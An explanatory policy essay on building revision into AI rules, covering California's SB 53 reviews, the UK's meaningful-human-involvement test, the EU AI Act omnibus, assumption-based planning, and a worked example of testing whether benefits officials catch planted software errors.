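California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires a yearly review of its own definitions. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts extra duties on those with revenue above $500 million. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's technology department must recommend whether to update these definitions. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must consider recent evidence, stakeholders' views and similar thresholds elsewhere. It must also consider whether developers can tell in advance if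 the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. The public had until June 2026 to comment.

The department only advises the legislature. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a California Assembly analysis, but lawmakers dropped that power. If the legislature ignores the report, the old definitions remain and the department writes another report the next year. The department's duty also covers only who falls under the law, not whether the safety plans that developers publish make anyone safer.

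### Whether reviews and expiry dates change rules

In the United States, a duty to review rules seems to do little by itself. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined more than 1,300 reviews that nine agencies had completed since 2001. Reviews that the law required most often ended without change, while voluntary ones led to action more often. In 2014 the GAO looked at 246 reviews under an Obama-era programme in which agencies selected the rules to review, and found that more than 90% led agencies to revise, clarify or remove text.

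The figures suggest that an agency's willingness to change a rule matters more than whether a review is scheduled. They don't prove that voluntary reviews are better, because agencies presumably chose rules they already wanted to change, and a required review may find nothing because the rule works. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, shows the same pattern. The Commission published its scheduled evaluations in 2020 and 2024, and neither led to a change in Article 22.

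A rule with a sunset clause expires unless it is renewed, but legislators can renew it with little thought. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress soon made 14 of them permanent. The other two lapsed in 2020, after several extensions, because the House and Senate couldn't agree on terms. The sunset clause forced Congress to debate the powers, but neither result depended on a finding about whether they had worked.

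In January 2021, the US health department adopted a rule under which nearly all its regulations would expire unless it reviewed them on time. It had found that 85% of those dating from before 1990 had never been edited. The next administration withdrew the rule before it took effect. Expiry dates are dangerous for protective rules because people lose the whole safeguard if the agency is short of staff or legislators are deadlocked. They also remove oversight without replacing it, whereas a false premise about oversight is usually a reason to replace it with something better.

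### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added the test of meaningful human involvement to the UK version of GDPR Article 22. The idea came from older guidance by the data protection authorities, not from a study of human reviewers commissioned by ministers.

The pressure to reform came instead from a government taskforce on growth, which in 2021 recommended abolishing Article 22, mainly because human review made automation costly. The government consulted on the proposal, and most people who responded on the point opposed it. The government kept the protection in a looser form, and a later government of the other main party reused much of the text. That later government promoted the whole act as worth £10 billion to the economy over ten years.

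The looser restriction matters more than the new test. Previously, an organisation could leave a significant decision to a machine only with the person's consent, under specific legal authority or where a contract required it. Now it can do so on most legal grounds, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. When it does, it must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

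Parliament's new rule therefore assumes that a claimant who has been treated wrongly will find out, complain and get a proper review, whereas the old rule assumed that a person involved before the decision would protect the claimant. There is reason to doubt the new assumption, because few people appeal against American insurers' refusals and complaints in New York are scarce.

Ministers can now define by regulation, with Parliament's approval, what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. A minister who learned that people were approving decisions in four seconds could rule that out fairly quickly. But ministers don't need evidence to use this power, so another minister could decide that a brief look is enough.

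### What drove the EU's omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act as part of a wider package to simplify digital law. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives reasons for each main change.

| Change | Reason that lawmakers gave | Evidence about how people use AI? |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules postponed | Late technical standards and national authorities made compliance harder than expected | No, the evidence concerned readiness |
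| Duty to ensure that staff understand AI reduced to supporting their learning | The duty burdened firms, especially small ones | No, the evidence concerned cost |
| Shorter registration for systems exempt from the high-risk category | More proportionate requirements | None cited |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of children or of people without their consent | Such systems were in widespread use | Yes |

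The European Commission's proposal says it had gathered evidence through a public consultation, a call for evidence, a panel of small firms and "reality checks" in which stakeholders described their experience. These are good ways to learn that standards are late, but, like the White House's request for comments, they are less likely to reach people harmed by automated decisions.

Politics also affected the timing. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), negotiators missed an expected deal in April 2026 because they disagreed about which products to cover, and then had to hurry because the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied in August. The original proposal would have started those rules once the Commission confirmed that standards were ready, or on a final date at the latest. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so the rules will now begin whether or not the standards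 exist.

The change to staff training weakens a safeguard that other parts of the Act rely on, because an overseer who doesn't understand a system is less likely to notice its errors. Lawmakers had no finding that training was useless. (Training has limits, as the Pakistani doctors' mistakes showed, but that would be a reason to add other protections.)

The registration change makes a false premise harder to detect. A provider that classes its software as preparatory must still enter it in an EU database and name the exemption it relies on, but it no longer has to summarise its reasons there. Authorities can ask for the full assessment, but researchers and claimants' lawyers no longer have the summary, which might have shown that the classification depended on caseworkers reading every file.

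The ban on sexual images is the best example of a revision prompted by how AI systems were used. The yearly review had identified the gap, and Parliament voted for the amendments less than four weeks after the Commission published the review. The review was probably not decisive, since negotiations were well advanced by then and the images that Grok had produced on X had already caused a public outcry. The harm was also obvious to anyone who saw such an image, whereas a wrongful refusal of benefits is rarely so easy to recognise.

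The ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, also departs from the Act's reliance on intended purpose. It covers systems built to produce such images, as well as systems for which this is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whose provider has not taken adequate precautions. A provider therefore can't avoid the ban by stating a different purpose. Elsewhere the omnibus moved towards relying on intent, defining a product's "safety function" by the purpose the provider intends, although a component still counts as safety-related if its failure would endanger people.

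Under a new provision, Article 75b, the Commission's AI Office may reopen an investigation that it closed in exchange for binding commitments from a company. It may do so if there has been "a material change in any of the facts" behind its decision, or if the company gave it incomplete or misleading information. For example, if a company promised that trained staff would review every output, and the AI Office later learned from logs that they had stopped, it could act without waiting for new legislation. But the provision applies to one company's commitments at a time, and the AI Office may decide to leave the case closed.

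## Proposals for triggers that force a revision

A revision trigger is a condition set in advance that, once met, obliges someone to review or change a rule. Existing law often lets officials correct a rule whose factual premise has failed, but particular evidence rarely obliges them to do so. Article 6(7) of the AI Act comes close to creating such an obligation, but the Commission still judges whether the evidence is "concrete and reliable" enough. A trigger would define what evidence is sufficient before anyone has seen the results.

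### Assumption-based planning

The method of listing a plan's assumptions and watching for signs of failure comes from military planning. The US Army used to plan decades ahead by extrapolating current trends, which became much less useful when the Soviet bloc collapsed. RAND, a research institute that works for the Army, developed an alternative. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, divided it into five steps:

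1. Identify the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would significantly change the plan.
2. Find the ones that could plausibly fail within the planning period.
3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in an assumption's vulnerability.
4. Define shaping actions, which mostly help to keep an assumption true.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

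If a rule relies on benefits officials to catch the software's errors, capping their caseloads would be a shaping action. Training a second team to decide cases from scratch, in case the officials can't catch the errors, would be a hedging action.

In a later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar wrote that the assumptions that most need watching are both "load-bearing" and "vulnerable". He suggested showing the list of assumptions to people who hadn't worked on the plan, because they may notice one so obvious to the planners that nobody wrote it down.

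Signposts are hard to choose. Shell once considered building an expensive platform to extract gas from the North Atlantic, assuming that gas prices would hold. An informal agreement among European countries limited Soviet gas sales, so Shell worried that better relations with Moscow would let in cheap gas. It needed to watch East–West politics because the price might not have fallen until after it had spent the money. Political signposts are often ambiguous, however. RAND's planners considered counting UN interventions to test whether the United Nations was replacing the United States as the world's policeman, but they couldn't say how many would show that it was.

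Planners may also watch for the wrong cause. The Army had assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. This assumption failed because the Soviet threat disappeared, which Dewar and colleagues noted planners would not have picked as the most likely cause. A regulator can reduce this problem by directly measuring whether its assumption still holds. If it measures how many errors officials catch, it will notice a decline whether the cause is fatigue, a new model or something nobody predicted.

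### Planned adaptation

*Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) looked for American programmes that already revised their rules as knowledge improved. To qualify, a programme needed an advance commitment to re-evaluate a policy from scratch and a systematic effort to gather new facts for that purpose. Five of the 32 reported initiatives qualified. Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that any agency had kept them. Some agencies had changed rules without learning much about their effects. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, by contrast, had published evaluations of its road safety rules, but the staff interviewed didn't know of anyone using them to adjust the rules.

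The most developed programme concerns air pollution. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits for six common pollutants every five years. Research staff summarise the evidence, outside scientists check the summary, and policy officials then consider whether to change the limit. The EPA has missed many deadlines, and several reviews began only after lawsuits and court orders. Even so, the reviews led it to tighten some limits, relax others and change what it measured. Early rules on airborne particles targeted visible black smoke, but researchers linked illness more strongly to smaller particles, so the EPA moved to particles under 10 micrometres and later under 2.5. A trigger based only on the original measurement could have missed the main health problem.

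All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule. In aviation, for example, the NTSB investigates crashes and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Congress made the NTSB independent in 1975, after a controversy over cargo doors that had failed in flight. This separation makes it harder for an agency to explain away evidence against its own rule.

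McCray and colleagues also argue that planned reviews create demand for research. If everyone treats a rule as final, nobody has much reason to pay for a study of its assumptions. Congress gave the EPA more money for particle research than the agency had asked for, and a ten-year programme aimed its studies at the coming reviews. The AI Act's yearly reviews could create a similar demand for experiments on human oversight.

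Interest in planned adaptation has since spread to newer technologies. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a 2016 conference where participants discussed its use in autonomous cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

### Proposals for AI

Several recent proposals would build revision into AI rules. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) recommends sunset clauses, review triggers and revision mechanisms to make adjustment routine. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) favours reviews linked to risk and capability thresholds. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), which scores national policies, gives its top mark only to review processes that include triggers for specific technological advances.

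Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, go into more detail. They would require an institution to prepare a "Validity Case", which states what it claims to know about people from an AI output and gives the evidence for that claim. It also lists in advance the changes that would require revalidation, such as a new model, patient population or workflow, and names someone who can suspend use. The assessor can reach four findings, each with its own response:

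| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it |
| The claim is meaningful but the evidence is insufficient | Gather more, narrow the use or hold off |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use, with monitoring |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | Suspend the affected use, investigate and reconsider past decisions |

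Suppose an employer has software that accurately predicts whether employees will stay for a year, and its managers treat a low score as a sign of laziness. Mukundan and colleagues would require the employer to withdraw the claim about laziness. The employer would also need new evidence before using the software to reject applicants automatically, because the software's record of accuracy covers only people the employer hired.

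*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), a paper on AI agents in finance, notes that every duty to keep a human in the loop assumes that people can oversee the system, and that automation erodes this ability. At a minimum, it calls for evidence that oversight remains "competent rather than ceremonial". It also proposes that firms use failures and near misses to test proposed policy changes, and accept a change only with evidence, approval and a plan for reversing it.

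Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" already triggers a reassessment of a system. The term covers changes made after the system reaches the market that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affect compliance or alter the intended purpose. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), an agent that merely chooses among documented tools or learns within a session has not been substantially modified. The trigger depends on changes in the software, so it would not apply if officials at a benefits office gradually stopped checking a system that had stayed the same.

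These proposals differ mostly in what they would revise. Revalidation tests one system in one setting, and it usually leads the institution to change how it uses the system. If many institutions fail the same test while following the law, the rule itself needs revision.

### The parts of a trigger

A working trigger for revising a rule needs seven parts. For example, the law might let benefits offices use software to recommend refusals because an official reviews each recommendation.

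| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Premise | Officials with a normal workload correct most of the software's wrong recommendations |
| Indicator | Their catch rate |
| Data source | 60 known errors that the regulator plants across randomly chosen offices |
| Threshold | The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is below 50% |
| Responsible body | An independent inspectorate runs the test, and the regulator decides what to do |
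| Deadline | The regulator publishes a reasoned decision within six months |
| Default if nobody acts | A second official must decide each refusal without seeing the recommendation |

The default matters most when the responsible body would prefer to do nothing. If the old text stays in place, that body loses little by delaying, while a sunset clause can remove the whole safeguard. The default in the table keeps claimants protected but burdens the regulator and the offices, which gives them a reason to find something better.

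### Dates, incidents, use and capability

| What sets off the review | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | The EPA's five-year reviews | Nobody has to notice a problem first | The facts may change long before the date |
| An incident | A plane crash | Investigators can find out exactly what failed | Harms that nobody notices never count |
| Measured use | A low catch rate on planted errors | It tests the premise itself | It costs money and requires access |
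| Capability | A model passes a set test of hacking ability | It can work before anyone is hurt | It says little about how people use the model |

The right trigger depends on the premise. A capability trigger suits the premise that a test environment can contain a model, because containment gets harder as models improve. It works poorly for the premise that caseworkers catch errors, because their attention may decline even if the model never changes. Incident triggers work better for crashes than for wrongful refusals.

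Legislators can combine these types of trigger. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) praises a 2004 American law on private spaceflight that barred certain safety rules until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. The law required companies to tell passengers about the risks and obtain their consent. This gave regulators time to gather data, but an incident trigger like this one permits protection only after a serious failure. That delay is easier to defend for space tourists, who accepted the risk, than for benefits claimants, who had no choice.

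For human oversight, a trigger based on measurement seems best, with a set review date as a backup. Measurements can reveal a problem early, and if they stop, someone will still check on the review date.

### Sixty planted errors

In the benefits example, the inspectorate selects cases whose correct outcome experienced caseworkers have settled. In 60 of them, it replaces the software's correct recommendation with a wrong one, then mixes these cases into the officials' ordinary work. The office's computer system holds back any letter or payment in those cases until the inspectorate has restored the correct decision.

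Officials catch 18 of the 60 errors, or 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 43%. Because the whole interval is below 50%, the trigger fires and the regulator has six months to decide what to do.

If the inspectorate had planted only 20 errors and officials had caught six, the catch rate would still be 30%, but the interval would run from about 15% to 52% and the trigger wouldn't fire. The regulator shouldn't report such an inconclusive result as evidence that officials' review works. The law should set a minimum sample, because a regulator could otherwise keep its tests small to avoid a review of the rule. If the true catch rate is 30%, the trigger will fire about 90% of the time with 60 planted errors, but only about 42% of the time with 20.

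Even with 60 errors, the trigger can miss a moderate problem. If officials' true catch rate is 40%, it will fire only about a third of the time. These calculations also treat the errors as independent. If a few officials handle most of them, or if the offices differ greatly, the true uncertainty is larger and the inspectorate needs more cases.

False alarms are rarer but still matter. If officials catch exactly half the errors, the trigger will fire by chance in about 2.6% of tests. A regulator that ran this test four times a year on 100 uses of AI, all with a true catch rate of 50%, would get about ten false alarms a year. Each would take up staff time and leave offices unsure whether they could keep their procedures. If the default then took effect, claimants might also wait longer for decisions.

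The regulator could avoid some unnecessary reviews by repeating the test before opening a full review. Two false alarms in a row would happen less than once in a thousand attempts. But if the real catch rate were 30%, both tests would raise an alarm only about 80% of the time, and claimants would remain exposed to errors while the regulator repeated the test. When those errors can do serious harm, the regulator should add a temporary safeguard after the first alarm.

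The 50% threshold is a value judgement. The inspectorate should also record how often officials overturn correct recommendations, because an official who rejected everything would catch all 60 errors and could still leave claimants worse off.

### Gaming and neglect

Firms and offices can learn to satisfy a published indicator without protecting anyone. Xufeng He simulated this in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026). Each market had 80 firms, which chose among seven strategies, from doing more than the law required to openly breaking it, and learned which ones benefited them. When the rule was easy for software to read, 41.1% of firms operated just inside the legal limit, compared with 36.7% under a vaguer rule. Average harm to consumers was also higher, at 0.202 compared with 0.175 on the model's scale.

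A regulator that adjusted the limit and its audits in response cut harm only to 0.194 and did not reliably reduce the crowding near the limit. A regulator that also randomised its audits and checked for actual harm cut harm to 0.177 without a larger audit budget. Most of the improvement came from the harm checks. The costs and harms of each strategy are assumptions, so these results show that such gaming is possible but not how common it is among real firms.

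An office could game a test that uses planted errors by teaching officials to recognise them or by assigning its best staff to the work during the test. The inspectorate should publish the method and the threshold but keep the timing and the cases secret. It should also have someone decide a sample of real cases again to check whether decisions for claimants are improving or officials have only learned to pass the test.

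Regulators may also ignore a trigger. Every American president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules, but Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, find that progress has been slow. They blame this partly on a mismatch between the goals of review and the institutions that carry it out. An agency might be asked to check whether a rule is still relevant, to improve it, or to learn lessons for other rules, and these are different jobs. Agencies also have practical reasons to resist. Some officials told McCray and colleagues that they barely had the money to write new rules, let alone re-examine old ones.

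The EPA's record suggests that outsiders need the right to sue over a missed deadline. They also need access to the test results, because a claimants' group can't enforce a threshold without knowing that officials fell below it.

### Legal certainty and one-way triggers

Frequent changes make rules harder to follow and enforce. McCray and colleagues ask whether it is fair to make someone comply with a rule that the agency may soon soften or remove. An agency that keeps revising its rules may also look weak or open to political pressure. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* (2019) recommends designing some rules so that agencies can test and readjust them, but it also weighs the drawbacks of change against the benefits.

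This objection helped defeat the Commission's plan to start the AI Act's high-risk rules once it had confirmed that standards were ready. In written comments to the Council of the EU, Denmark supported "definitive deadlines" instead. When the Council announced the final law, it promised "greater legal certainty" (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*).

Firms had good reason to prefer a fixed date, because they could hardly have predicted when the Commission would give its confirmation. A trigger for review is less disruptive if it starts an inquiry and the law gives everyone time to adapt to any change. It may even be more predictable than the usual alternative, a hurried amendment after a scandal. The law could also set a minimum period between changes, with an exception for serious danger.

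Another worry is that triggers will only loosen rules. In its response to the White House, ICLE called for a systematic audit of federal rules that assume a human operator, and for expiry dates and compulsory reviews in future AI rules. It gave a fair example of the harm outdated rules can do. General Motors applied in January 2018 for an exemption for a self-driving car, NHTSA took 15 months just to reach the public comment stage, and the company withdrew in 2020. But such an audit would miss lost protections, which the White House's questions also left out.

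A trigger can lead to either stricter or looser rules, as the EPA's reviews show. *Colorado Self-Executing AI Regulation Statute*, a draft ballot initiative, would introduce a full set of AI rules automatically once automated infrastructure in the state passed certain thresholds. The rules wouldn't depend on a reluctant legislature, but nobody would have checked them against the technology that actually arrived. A more cautious design would use the same measurement to prompt either kind of review. A catch rate well below the threshold would lead to a review of whether claimants need more protection, while consistently accurate software and frequent mistakes by reviewers would lead to a review of whether the duty still helps.

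### Leaving adaptation to courts

Some scholars would avoid the problem by writing fewer rules about particular technologies. Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that lawmakers tend to greet inventions with wonder, then fear, then hasty legislation. He says they can't learn enough about a fast-moving technology, large companies influence the laws they write, and complicated procedures discourage agencies from updating the rules. His example is Mississippi, where the small platform Bluesky stopped operating after a state law required social media platforms to verify users' ages. He would rely mostly on general laws about fraud, negligence, contracts and crime, which courts can apply to new facts case by case.

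The argument is strong where a general duty contains fewer assumptions about use. A duty to take reasonable care doesn't presume that a car has a driver or that an official reads every file. Judges can also take account of new evidence without waiting for a threshold. ICLE adds that regulators who wait can write better rules once they know how people use the technology.

A court can adapt the law only if someone brings a case, and a wronged claimant may never learn that she has one. Even if she sues, the court will see her file and perhaps a few others, but not how often human reviewers catch errors across the country. Judges may also assume that human review amounts to reasonable care, which would bring the untested premise back into general law. Courts are therefore better placed to deal with visible injuries than with errors spread thinly across thousands of decisions, which someone has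 to measure.

### Responses to a failed premise

When the catch rate is low, the regulator needs to find out why before deciding what to do about the rule. In the benefits example, the inspectorate could repeat the test with a smaller caseload. If officials then caught 42 of 60 errors, lack of time would be a likely cause. If they still caught about 18, they probably couldn't tell wrong recommendations from right ones.

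If an office has broken an existing caseload limit, the regulator should enforce that limit. If the law has no such limit, it needs one. If officials can't recognise the errors even with enough time, the regulator should change the safeguard, for instance by giving officials independent information or by letting the software approve claims but not recommend refusals.

Sometimes the safeguard works but doesn't reach the people who need it. If the errors came from summarising software that the law had exempted as preparatory, widening the rule's scope would do more good than retraining officials. A regulator may not have the power to widen it, so it should state in its decision which changes it can make and which it must ask the legislature for.

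Repeal makes sense when a requirement no longer serves any purpose, such as a foot-operated brake in a car that nobody drives. Repealing human review is harder to justify. Even officials who catch only 30% of wrongful refusals help claimants overall, unless they introduce more errors than they correct. If they do, claimants may still be owed an answer from a person. If the regulator decides to end the review, it should have the replacement working first.
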